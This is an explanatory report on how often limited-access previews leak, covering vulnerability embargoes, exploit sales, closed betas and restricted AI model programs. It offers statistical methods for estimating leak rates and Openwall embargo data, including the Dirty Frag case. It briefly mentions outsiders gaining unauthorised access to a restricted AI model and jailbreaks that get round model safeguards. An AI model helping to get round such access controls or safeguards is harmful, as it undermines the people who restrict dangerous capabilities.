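# How often limited-access technology previews leak, and what predicts it

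## Limited-access programs and what counts as a leak

A limited-access program gives selected recipients an unreleased or restricted product, on condition that they keep it secret or use it only in agreed ways. The protected thing, or artifact, may be a report of a software flaw, a working attack on that flaw, an early software build, or access to an AI model.

Limited-access programs vary widely in how well they keep secrets. A report of a software flaw can circulate among dozens of software makers and stay private for the week they need to prepare a fix. Linux distributors share such reports through a mailing list whose rules, published in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, allow at most 14 days of secrecy, with fewer than seven preferred. By contrast, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report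 that outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Anthropic had restricted access to the AI model because of its skill at finding software flaws.

Distributors receive text that anyone can copy, while Mythos users receive answers from a computer that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. Comparing the two programs' records requires a definition of "leak" that covers both kinds of access.

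### Four kinds of program

A zero-day is a software flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix. A person who finds one and wants it repaired normally tells the maker before the public, and those who know agree to an embargo, which means they stay silent until a set date while they prepare the fix. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes flaw reports between finders and software makers. Its *Embargo Principles* treats an embargo as a social agreement rather than a contract. Participants may leave whenever they like, but others may not invite them next time. The document recommends that an embargo last between a few days and a few months.

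Recipients get a description of the flaw, often a draft fix, and sometimes an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner did not intend. The people who write the fix are told first. Companies that build the affected component into their own products are usually told later, and operators of large services are sometimes told early too, if they can protect themselves before the fix is ready. There can be many recipients. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* reports that the centre notified 1,643 vendors about the flaws in Log4j, a logging component used in many products, and each vendor is likely to put several people on a case. Telling only one company could keep the report contained, but that company could not ship updates for everyone else's products.

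An exploit sale, by contrast, is not meant to lead to a fix. An exploit broker buys working attacks from the people who write them and resells them, usually to governments. Police, intelligence and military agencies then use them to get into phones and computers. The customer receives the code and may also pay for updates that keep it working. There is no release date. The exploit is worth keeping secret until someone reports the flaw or the maker finds it, because a fix removes most of what the customer paid for. The finder could keep the exploit instead of selling it, but would earn nothing, and breaking into other people's devices is a crime for nearly everyone without a government's legal authority.

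In a closed beta, a software maker gives a build that is not ready for sale to chosen customers, hardware partners or volunteers for some weeks or months, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The need for secrecy ends when the software is released. The maker uses outside testers because its own staff cannot reproduce the range of users' machines, files and habits. Testers generally install a copy on their own machines, although some builds run only when connected to the maker's servers.

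AI trusted-tester programs look like closed betas and often serve the purpose of an embargo. Participants normally get hosted access, which means they send requests to a model on servers that the provider controls, and the provider can log the traffic and cut it off. They do not normally get the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the program behind Mythos Preview, gave hosted access to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic needed outside participants because it could not fix the world's software alone. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic limited access to give the software industry time to prepare.

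Some limited-access programs offer extra permissions rather than a more capable model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not intend this model to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5, and had mainly trained it to refuse fewer security requests. Limited-access programs also do not always lead to a public release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model open only to vetted organisations, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

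### What a leak is

A leak happens when someone outside the permitted group obtains the artifact, or the use of it, through a recipient, a supplier, an intruder or the provider's own mistake. Motive does not matter, so carelessly forwarding the artifact and stealing it both count.

The permitted group is the people the program's terms allow, not everyone at a participating organisation. Openwall lets a member share a report only with colleagues who need it to fix the flaw or, in rare cases, to protect essential infrastructure, and only once they have accepted the same terms. Any other colleague is outside the group. Under CERT/CC's norms, however, adding a participant who accepts the embargo does not count as release, so the group can grow considerably without a leak.

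The words "or the use of it" cover hosted products. If an outsider gets into a hosted model and asks it questions, that unauthorised use counts as a leak. The outsider has what the program was supposed to withhold, even without obtaining a copy.

Lists of leaks include several other kinds of event that should not be counted. One is news that the artifact exists. A journalist may learn that a company is testing a new model, or forum users may guess from a burst of activity that a serious flaw is under embargo, without anyone outside the program obtaining the model or the details of the flaw. Such news can do harm, and Openwall forbids its members even to hint at a report. A hint gives attackers an idea of where to look, but they still have to find the flaw.

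Independent rediscovery can look like a leak because in both cases an outsider knows about the flaw. Two researchers examining the same code can find the same mistake without any contact. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises a vendor who receives a second report during an embargo to check that it is independent and not the first report arriving by another route. If it is independent, the vendor should consider publishing sooner, because a flaw that two people have found is evidently not hard to find. The rough equivalent for AI models is another developer independently training a comparable model, which is not a leak. The Glasswing announcement, in the passage that Willison quotes, predicted that similar abilities would spread before long.

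An embargo can also end before its planned date without a leak. CERT/CC tells participants to be ready to end an embargo immediately if there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, and those attackers may have found it before the embargo began. Vendors may also finish the fix sooner than expected and agree on an earlier date. A report can also leak to one person who tells nobody, and the embargo then runs its full course. The number of leaks could therefore be higher or lower than the number of embargoes that end early.

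Misuse by a permitted user is harder to separate from leaking, partly because program rules group the two together. Openwall's definition of a leak covers both sharing a report and using it beyond what the policy allows, so it would include a member using an embargoed flaw to attack someone. Under the definition above, that member has misused the report but not leaked it, since no outsider received anything. The rules of Daybreak, OpenAI's program for approved security users, also cover both. They forbid customers to test systems without authorisation, which is misuse, and to share, resell or proxy their access, which causes a leak (to proxy is to pass other people's requests through one's own account).

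Jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, count as misuse when the person already has permission to use the model. This is open to dispute, because a thorough jailbreak would give the public much of what vetted customers have when the public and restricted versions share one underlying model, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do. Such a jailbreak should still be counted separately, because it would work just as well if the restricted program had no participants.

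### How far a leak goes

Leaks can range from a stranger using a hosted model for a few hours to a copy of the model appearing on a public website. The scale below rates each leak by the most that any outsider obtained.

| Severity | Example | What the provider can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Existence known | A newspaper reports that a company is testing an unreleased model | Nothing, though the news may matter little |
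| Details known | An outsider learns which part of a program contains the flaw, or reads a model's confidential test results | Nothing directly; a fix can make knowledge of a flaw nearly worthless |
| Outsider can use it | A stranger logs in to a hosted model through a borrowed account | Future use, by closing the account or the service |
| Outsider holds a copy | A thief has the exploit code, the beta build or the model weights | Very little; the provider can rarely verify that no copy remains |
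| Copy is public | Anyone can download it | Nothing |

"Existence known" is never a leak on its own. Whether "details known" counts as a leak depends on the artifact. Knowing the details of a flaw report counts, because the report consists of them. Knowing the flaw behind an exploit also counts, because a skilled programmer can use it to write a new attack. For a software build or a model, details only describe the artifact, so the leak begins when an outsider can use or copy it.

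Flaw reports fit the scale a little awkwardly, because knowing a report's contents is almost the same as having a copy. A report received privately is classed as "details known" unless it came with working exploit code, and one posted in full on the open web is classed as "copy is public". Knowing the details is still different from having a working attack. Openwall lets reporters hold back exploit code when they publish a flaw and encourages them to release it 1 to 30 days later, a delay that may match the reporters' estimate of how long others would need to write their own.

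Hosted access is the only kind that a provider can properly take back. Anthropic received a US government directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was disabling two models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Around 100 US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic then announced that it would begin the wider restoration on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The cause was an export-control order, not a leak, but a provider could cut off access the same way after a leak. The provider must first notice the intruder, however, and cutting off access does not recover a list of flaws that the intruder has already extracted. Logs help with both problems, and Anthropic by default requires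 customers of its Mythos models to accept 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring.

Once users install a fix for a software flaw, every copy of the report describing the flaw loses its value, as does every exploit based on that report. Stolen model weights have no such remedy, because anyone with a copy can keep running the old model even after the developer releases a better one.

### Confirmed, admitted and suspected leaks

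A leak is confirmed when other people can check the evidence: the artifact turns up in public, a court finds that someone passed it on, or an independent investigator publishes traces of the leak. It is admitted when the provider, or the recipient responsible, states that it happened. Any other reported leak is suspected, including those based only on anonymous press accounts, accusations between participants or inferences from timing.

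A provider that announces an investigation has not admitted anything. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview, as quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. That reply alone would leave the case classed as suspected. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of impact on its core systems, which bears on the extent of any unauthorized access but does not settle whether it occurred.

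The main figure includes both confirmed and admitted leaks. Suspected leaks are counted separately, so that readers can calculate the rate with or without them. Independent rediscoveries, early endings and misuse each have their own count where the records allow. Each event counts once, however many files, people or news outlets it involves, and at the highest severity that the evidence supports. A suspected leak moves to the main figure if it is later admitted.

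Treating an admission as equal to proof is a judgement call. A provider has little reason to invent a leak but good reason to understate one, so an admission is better evidence that a leak occurred than of its extent. Admissions are also more likely in some programs than in others. Openwall requires a member who causes a leak to urgently notify the reporter and the list, then investigate and disclose the leak's exact extent. A government agency that loses an exploit it bought from a broker does not have to tell the public.

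### Three invented cases

Suppose that on the fifth day of an embargo a distributor ships the fix to its customers with a note about "stability improvements", and a student works out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. This counts as a leak through a recipient rather than a rediscovery, even though nobody told the student about the flaw, because the student worked from information that came out of the program. Openwall's policy forbids members to ship undocumented fixes during an embargo partly for this reason. The severity is "details known". If the distributor admits shipping the fix, the leak is recorded as admitted. If the vendors then decide to publish early, that is recorded separately under early endings.

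Suppose a researcher reports a flaw nine days after its embargo began, and her flatmate works for one of the vendors in the program. If her notes show that she found the flaw before the vendor heard of it, the case is an independent rediscovery. If her notes begin two days after the vendor received the report, it is a suspected leak, and remains one until a message turns up or one of the two says what happened. If the flatmate told her only that "something bad" was coming in one of the vendor's products, without saying what it was or which part of the product it affected, the case is neither. The flatmate did not disclose the flaw itself, so there was no leak, but she had help from inside the program, so the rediscovery was not independent. That case is recorded as "existence known" and left out of both totals.

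In the last case, a bank analyst has approved access to a restricted AI model. A friend at a firm without access sends the analyst some code, and the analyst runs it through the model and returns a list of flaws. This is a leak with severity "outsider can use it", because the friend set the task and received the answer, even though the friend never had a password or saw the model. The provider can close the analyst's account, but the friend keeps the list. If the analyst, acting alone, had instead used the model to break into the servers of the friend's firm, that would be misuse and not a leak, even if the damage were far greater, because no outsider would have had use of the model.

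## How to turn known leaks into a leak rate

A leak rate is the number of leaks divided by the exposure, meaning the programs, participants and time in which a leak could have happened. A list of famous leaks isn't enough to calculate one because it leaves out the programs that didn't leak. Ten known leaks could come from 20 programs or from 20,000. News archives and court files record leaks fairly well, but hardly anyone records exposure, because a beta test that stays private gives journalists nothing to report.

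Drug regulators have a similar problem. Once a drug is on sale, doctors and patients report only the side effects they notice and think worth reporting. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Press coverage of leaks is probably even less complete, because people who leak have reasons to hide it.

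### From one participant to many

In the simplest model, every participant has the same chance p of leaking during the program, and nobody's behaviour affects anybody else's. Each participant keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so all n participants keep it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here is how that chance grows if p is 1%, an invented figure:

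| Participants (n) | n × p | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 300% | 95.1% |

Up to about ten participants, the risk of a leak grows almost linearly, so multiplying n by p gives nearly the right answer. After that, the curve flattens as the risk approaches 100%. Going from 50 participants to 100 adds 24 percentage points, but going from 300 to 350 adds only two. Where the curve bends depends on the product of n and p. If p were 0.01%, growth would stay nearly linear up to a thousand participants.

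This formula ignores how long a program lasts, so it is poorly suited to comparing a two-week embargo with a two-year preview. A second version uses a constant rate r, the expected number of leaks per participant per year. Over t years, n participants produce rnt leaks on average, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−rnt). The product nt is the exposure in participant-years.

Suppose r is 0.2% a year. If 50 people are under an embargo for 14 days, the longest that the Linux distributors' list allows, the exposure is about 1.9 participant-years and the chance of a leak is 0.4%. Over two years, the same 50 people accumulate 100 participant-years, and the chance rises to 18%. With 500 people over two years, it is 86%. The risk here depends only on the number of people multiplied by the time, so 500 people for one month carry the same risk as 50 people for ten months.

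That assumption may well be false. The risk could be highest in the first days, when many new accounts open at once and public curiosity is greatest. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. If leaks are concentrated in the first days, a rate estimated from short programs will be too high for long ones.

### Four in a million

The best-known attempt to measure r comes from the study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would involve too many people to stay secret for long. He started from three American secrets that came out. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance program, in 2013. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis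 and withheld treatment. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI in 1998.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross starts with N people who each have a yearly chance p of leaking. The chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Ross treats φ as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − exp(−tφ). Since N and t are known or estimated, a value for L is enough to solve for p.

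Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, L had reached at least 50%. For PRISM, setting L to exactly 50% makes φ equal to 0.693 divided by 6, or about 0.116 a year. Spreading that over 30,000 people gives 4.09 in a million. The arithmetic is right, but the 50% is a convention that amounts to assuming each secret lasted at least about as long as a typical secret of its kind.

The result is a lower limit rather than a best guess, because he deliberately took the largest plausible headcounts and the longest realistic durations, both of which push p down, and then used the smallest of the three values. A low p suited his argument that the conspiracy theory fails if even people this discreet could not keep a secret among hundreds of thousands. Anyone planning an access program needs to err toward a higher p. Under the simple model, the chance of a leak within a year among 1,000 participants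 is 0.4% at the PRISM rate and about 22% at the FBI rate.

The paper also contained a mathematical error, which a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out within days in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. For groups that shrink as members die or leave, the formula applied the group's final size to the whole period. The plotted chance that the secret had already come out therefore rose and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the product tφ with a sum over time that counts the people present at each moment. The four-in-a-million figure and the results for groups of constant size did not change. For an access program whose membership changes, the corrected method is nearly the same as adding up participant-years.

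The corrected formula also gives different answers depending on the unit of time, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1 per unit, however many people know the secret. The 2016 paper counts in years, and 714,000 people take 3.17 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) converts essentially the same rate to weeks, and 886,640 people then take only 45 weeks. The somewhat larger group explains little of the difference, most of which comes from raising the ceiling from one exposure a year to one a week. The formula 1 − exp(−rnt) has no ceiling and gives the same answer in any unit. The two formulas nearly agree for groups of a few thousand or fewer, so access programs can ignore the problem.

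### What three exposed secrets leave out

The most damaging objection is that all three secrets came out. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can calculate what fraction of secrets fail without knowing how many have held, and the ones that held are by definition missing from the data.

Suppose 1,000 secrets each have a 1% yearly risk of exposure, and a researcher checks them after six years. About 58 will have come out, after an average of three years. Applying the 50% convention to those 58 alone gives a yearly risk of 0.693 divided by 3, or 23%, which is 23 times too high. Dividing the 58 exposures by the total number of years that all 1,000 secrets stayed secret, about 5,820, gives the correct 1%.

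Grimes conceded that using exposed cases might make his rate too high, but thought that his generous headcounts more than made up for it. Headcounts that are too high do lower the rate, but the sizes of both errors are unknown, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the figure of 30,000 used for PRISM is the NSA's whole workforce "from director down to janitor", when the people who knew about the program may have numbered in the hundreds or tens. With 300 insiders, the same calculation gives about 409 leaks per million people per year, a hundred times the published figure.

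The durations are also disputable. The paper dates the Tuskegee secret from 1947, when, in its author's view, the availability of penicillin made the study unethical. Hagen replies that the doctors had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years, and that the ethics of the study are irrelevant to how long people kept quiet about it. At 40 years, the rate falls to 2.6 in a million, below the value the paper presented as most favourable to secrecy.

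The paper also assumes that one leak is enough to expose a secret, but Hagen lists people who revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Snowden did, including Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, in 2006. Few people paid attention until Snowden produced documents, so the six years measure the time until the public accepted the story rather than until the first leak. This matters more for access programs than for conspiracy theories, because an access program has leaked as soon as one outsider obtains the artifact. A rate based on public exposure will therefore be too low.

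It is also unclear whom to count. None of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, a point Hagen quotes from the philosopher M Dentith. They worked in the same institutions and were in a position to find out. In an access program, the equivalent people would be system administrators and office-mates, whom a participant list may well omit.

Even with perfect records, three cases would be very few. If a secret with a constant yearly risk of exposure comes out after six years, that one duration is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.61 exposures a year at the usual 95% level, a nearly 150-fold range. In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, the paper's handling editor replied that three values were better than none. That is a fair reason to publish them, but four in a million should not serve as the leak rate of a beta test or an AI preview. All three cases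 also come from large American institutions, as Robbins notes, and none involves a group of ten or twenty people.

Economists who study cartels have dealt with the same selection problem more carefully. Competition authorities learn about cartels from the ones they catch, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Are Antitrust Officials Using a Flawed Framework to Find Cartels?* explains. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, built a model in which cartels form, collapse and sometimes get caught, and used it to bound the bias. The direction of the bias can vary. Investigators have more years to find a long-lived cartel, so the discovered ones can look more durable than the rest. The same could happen with leaks if investigators mainly uncover long-running programs.

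### When participants do not act independently

Both formulas multiply the participants' chances of staying quiet, which is correct only if those chances are independent. In access programs they usually are not, and the effect on the result depends on the reason they are not.

Participants differ in motive and care. Suppose a program has 100 participants. Ninety-nine each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, and one, who is in debt and knows a buyer, has a 20% chance. The program then has about a 27.5% chance of leaking. Giving everyone the average chance of 0.3% yields 26%, so averaging barely changes the estimate for the program. But the average is a poor guide to whom to admit. Removing the person in debt cuts the program's risk to about 9%, while removing ten of the others cuts it by less than one percentage point.

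Differences between whole programs cause larger errors in the simple model. Suppose that in half of all programs nobody ever leaks, and in the other half each participant has a 2% chance of leaking. The average chance is 1%, so the simple model predicts that 63% of programs with 100 participants will leak. The true figure is 43%, and it can never exceed 50%, however large the programs are.

Colleagues also share computers, passwords and office networks. If ten companies each enrol ten people in a program, and each company has a 2% chance of an intrusion that exposes everything its staff can see, the program has an 18% chance of leaking. An analyst who counts only people would estimate a rate of about 0.2% per participant, and would predict an 86% risk if the same companies each enrolled 100 people. But if intrusions depend on a company's security and not on how many of its staff take part,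 the risk would stay at 18%. Adding an eleventh company would raise it to 20%. Participants and participating organisations therefore need separate counts.

At the extreme, a single break-in at the provider exposes everybody's secret at once. If that has probability s, the chance of a leak becomes 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)^n. With s at 3% and p at 0.1%, the risk is 3.1% for a program with one participant, 4.0% with ten and 12.2% with 100. Going from ten participants to 100 only triples the risk. Cutting the participant list cannot bring the risk below 3%, but better security at the provider could.

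Leaks can be far from independent, as the CIA's loss of its hacking tools shows. WikiLeaks began to publish the tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. According to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020), the unit that made them had not divided its network to keep access to different tools separate, employees shared administrator passwords, and nothing restricted the use of thumb drives. A single theft caused what the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the largest data loss in the agency's history. Someone who treated each tool as a separate secret with its own small risk would have expected occasional losses of single tools.

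### Unnoticed leaks and famous ones

Vault 7 also shows how a leak can go uncounted. According to the passage of the task force's report that TechTarget quotes, the stolen data sat on a system that did not monitor its users, and the agency learned of the loss about a year later, from WikiLeaks' announcement. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, quotes the task force as writing that if the thief had given the tools to a hostile state instead of publishing them, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

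Undetected leaks make the count too low, by different amounts in different programs. The provider of a hosted model can search its logs for suspicious accounts, but a company may not notice that someone has copied its exploit code, because it still has the original. If exploit sellers report fewer leaks than AI companies do, they may keep secrets better or they may detect fewer of their leaks. Slow detection also makes recent programs look safer than older ones, because some of their leaks have not been detected yet.

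Unnoticed leaks make the estimated rate too low, while relying on news reports can make it too high, because programs with no known leak rarely make the news. Suppose 200 programs ran and ten leaked, a true rate of 5%, but only six of the leaks were noticed. A researcher with a complete register of programs would report six leaks in 200, or 3%. A researcher who relied on news reports might find five of those six leaks but only 40 of the programs with no known leak, and would report five in 45, or 11%. A complete register removes the error from news coverage, but correcting for unnoticed leaks also requires an estimate of the share of leaks that are noticed.

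Suspected leaks make the count less accurate in an unpredictable direction, because some are real and others are not. Famous programs also attract more suspicion because more people are watching them.

### What a small count can support

Even an unbiased count may include only two leaks, or none, which leaves the true leak rate uncertain. A confidence interval is the usual way to express that uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of many repeated studies.

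If two out of 25 programs leaked, the observed rate is 8%, and the exact 95% binomial interval for the true rate runs from 1.0% to 26%. At the lower limit, two or more leaks would occur only 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The data therefore fit a true rate of one in a hundred almost as well as a rate of one in four. If three more of the 25 programs had suspected leaks, including them would raise the observed rate to 20%, with an interval from 7% to 41%.

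Many textbooks approximate the 95% interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For two leaks in 25 this gives −3% to 19%, but a leak rate can't be negative. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found this standard interval unreliable far more often than textbooks indicate. The Wilson interval, one of two they recommend for small samples, gives 2% to 25% here. The exact interval is a little wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, whatever the true rate.

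The calculation for leaks per participant-year is similar but uses the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events, instead of the binomial. Two leaks in 1,000 participant-years give an observed rate of 0.2% a year and an exact interval from 0.024% to 0.72%, a thirtyfold range. Both intervals also assume that the leaks are independent. If all 25 programs ran on one provider's server, a single weakness could affect them all, and the interval would understate the real uncertainty.

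With no leaks, the shortcut fails and gives an interval from zero to zero. Surgeons who reported series of operations without a death faced the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple remedy in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If an event has not happened in N cases, and N is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/N.

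The rule follows from the participant model. If each program leaks with probability p, then N programs all hold with probability (1 − p)^N. The upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives almost exactly 3/N when N is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 40 beta tests with no known leak the rule gives 7.5%, against 7.2% from the full equation. For ten tests it gives 30% against 26%, which is why the rule asks for more than 30 cases. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a stricter limit of about 4.6/N. (The two-sided exact interval described above leaves only 2.5% at each end, so for zero leaks its upper limit is about 3.7/N.)

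Zero known leaks may also mean that nobody looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers searched, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to leaks. If providers notice only half of all leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate for 40 beta tests with no known leaks doubles to about 15%.

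By the same rule, a program would need about 730,000 participant-years without a leak to show with 95% confidence that its participants leak less often than Grimes's rate of 4.09 leaks per million people per year. With 1,000 participants, that would take about 730 years.

Treating an upper limit as an estimate, though, can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that limits chosen out of caution may backfire when people use them in later calculations. If a long-established type of program has had 400 runs without a leak and a new type has had ten, their upper limits are 0.75% and 26%. A planner who used these limits as estimates would treat the new type as about 35 times as likely to leak, although neither has ever leaked.

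The paper recommends stating a prior estimate openly and then updating it with the data. For example, a planner might judge from similar programs that about one in 20 leaks, and give that judgement the weight of 20 observed programs. After 40 programs without a leak, the estimate becomes one in 60, or 1.7%. A planner who started from one in five, with the same weight, would arrive at four in 60, or 6.7%. Forty programs are too few to settle the disagreement, but stating both prior estimates shows where it comes from.

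## How often vulnerability embargoes end early

Most limited-access programs leave no public trace when they go well, but the private mailing lists for Linux distributors are an exception. Openwall, which hosts them, publishes tables with a row for every flaw report, showing when it arrived, when it became public and the planned release date. The tables therefore include the uneventful cases that lists of famous leaks omit.

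From January 2024 to October 2026, 274 reports were recorded under embargo, and six of those embargoes (2.2%) ended before the planned date. No public evidence shows that a list member leaked any of the six, though the cause is unclear in three.

### Who gets early warning

A distributor combines the Linux kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and enforces users' permissions) with thousands of other programs and sends updates to its users. When someone finds a flaw in one of those programs, every distributor that ships the program needs to prepare its own update. The linux-distros list reaches only Linux distributors, while the distros list also reaches makers of other Unix-like systems.

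To join, a distributor must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of shipping security fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming known. Openwall reasons that users of a slower distributor would gain little from a week's notice. A current member, or an unaffiliated person with years of activity on the public list oss-security, must vouch for at least one of the applicant's staff. Distributors apply in public. Openwall subscribes individuals, not shared addresses, and encrypts every message to each subscriber's own key.

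The person reporting a flaw proposes a release date within the 14-day limit. Members must keep the flaw secret until then, unless other people publish substantially all the details first. When the embargo ends, the reporter must post to oss-security with enough detail for non-members to fix the flaw too, so the embargoes can be counted from these posts.

Members must admit their leaks to the reporter and the list, but they don't have to tell the public. Openwall has intended to publish all list messages after a delay but has not set up a way to do it. If a member admitted a leak privately and the embargo still ended on schedule, the leak might never appear in the public record.

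### The count

| Period | Embargoed reports | Average days | Median days | Ended early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 56 | 6.95 | 7.41 | 0 |
| 2025 | 79 | 6.95 | 6.99 | 1 |
| January to October 2026 | 139 | 8.62 | 6.73 | 5 |

Openwall received one more report in 2024 but left it out of the averages because the flaw was already public when the report reached the list.

The tables quote each planned date in the reporter's own words, and some dates moved, so the count needs a rule. An embargo counts here as ending early if the flaw appeared on oss-security at least a calendar day before the first planned date that the list's limits allowed. This excludes three reports that came out between five minutes and an hour ahead of schedule. It also excludes a kernel flaw from March 2025 that came out a day before its revised date, because its original date had passed 11 days earlier. About a dozen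 reports had no planned date, so their embargoes could not end early.

The rate is 3.6% for 2026 (exact 95% interval 1.2% to 8.2%) and 2.2% for the whole period (0.8% to 4.7%). The rise in 2026 may be real, but six cases are too few to establish it. If every report had carried the same risk throughout, there would still have been about an 11% chance that at least five of the six would fall in 2026. The reports are also not fully independent. In spring 2026 the developers of curl, a program for transferring data, filed ten flaws as separate reports but released them on only two dates.

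Openwall's figures for 2026 add up to about 1,200 embargo-days, with one embargo ending early for every 240. This total overstates how long the reports stayed secret, because nine of them took between 17 and 58 days to reach the public list, despite the 14-day limit, and two of those nine had already appeared elsewhere after 6 and 11 days. Counting at most 14 days per report gives one early ending for every 200 embargo-days.

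Solar Designer (2017), in *(linux-)distros list use statistics*, discussed an early version of the statistics that listed embargoes of 96 and 28 days for two kernel flaws. The present tables count an embargo only from when a report reaches the private lists, and by then the affected program's own developers have often known about it for a week or more. The tables therefore measure only how well the distributors' stage of an embargo holds.

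A constant daily risk of an early ending fits the record badly. All five early endings in 2026 came within two days of the report reaching the lists. Those first two days account for at most 23% of that year's embargo-days, so if the risk were constant, the chance of all five falling there would be less than one in a thousand. Choosing the two-day cut-off after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast. Even so, halving a 14-day embargo would probably reduce the chance of an early ending by much less than half.

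| Flaw | Reached the lists | First planned date | Public | Time in private | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd | 23 December 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 28 December | 4.4 days | The reporter posted it |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May 2026 | 12 May | 7 May | 4.0 hours | An outsider built an exploit from a public fix |
| ptrace | 14 May | 20 May | 15 May | 3.4 hours | Exploits appeared after a public fix |
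| uutils | 19 August | 26 August | 20 August | 1.0 day | Already public; unclear who disclosed it |
| eMudhra certificates | 19 October | 2 November | 20 October | 0.9 days | Unexplained |
| PHP | 19 October | 22 October | 21 October | 2.0 days | Unexplained |

### Dirty Frag

Dirty Frag lets anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. It combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code that let the user tamper with the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of files. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes the attack as highly reliable because it needs no precise timing and does not crash the machine when it fails.

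Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported both flaws privately to the kernel's developers on 29 and 30 April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). He also sent patches to netdev, the public mailing list for the kernel's networking code. Kernel patches often go through public review, and secrecy then depends on nobody noticing that an ordinary-looking change fixes a security flaw. A fix for one of the flaws entered the public code on 5 May.

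Kim sent full details of the flaw and a working exploit to the distributors' list at 15:01 UTC on 7 May, under an embargo that was to last five days. His timeline includes an agreement that he would publish his own exploit if a third party published one first. By 18:59 the same day, the flaw was on the public oss-security mailing list. A commenter copied Kim's timeline into *Dirtyfrag*, a thread started by the user flipped.

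A third party had published an exploit, and The Record's *dirty frag linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that nobody knew who it was. At that point it was reasonable to suspect a leak from the list, especially since the exploit came out on the same day as the private report.

The outsider, SiCk (2026), explained that evening in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, a post to oss-security, that the exploit came from the public fix. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, had publicly compared that fix to Copy Fail, a serious kernel flaw disclosed in late April. SiCk read the changed code, worked out what it repaired, and built an attack on unpatched machines. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know the planned date. This is SiCk's own account, but the public code and Spengler's comparison are enough to explain the exploit without a leak.

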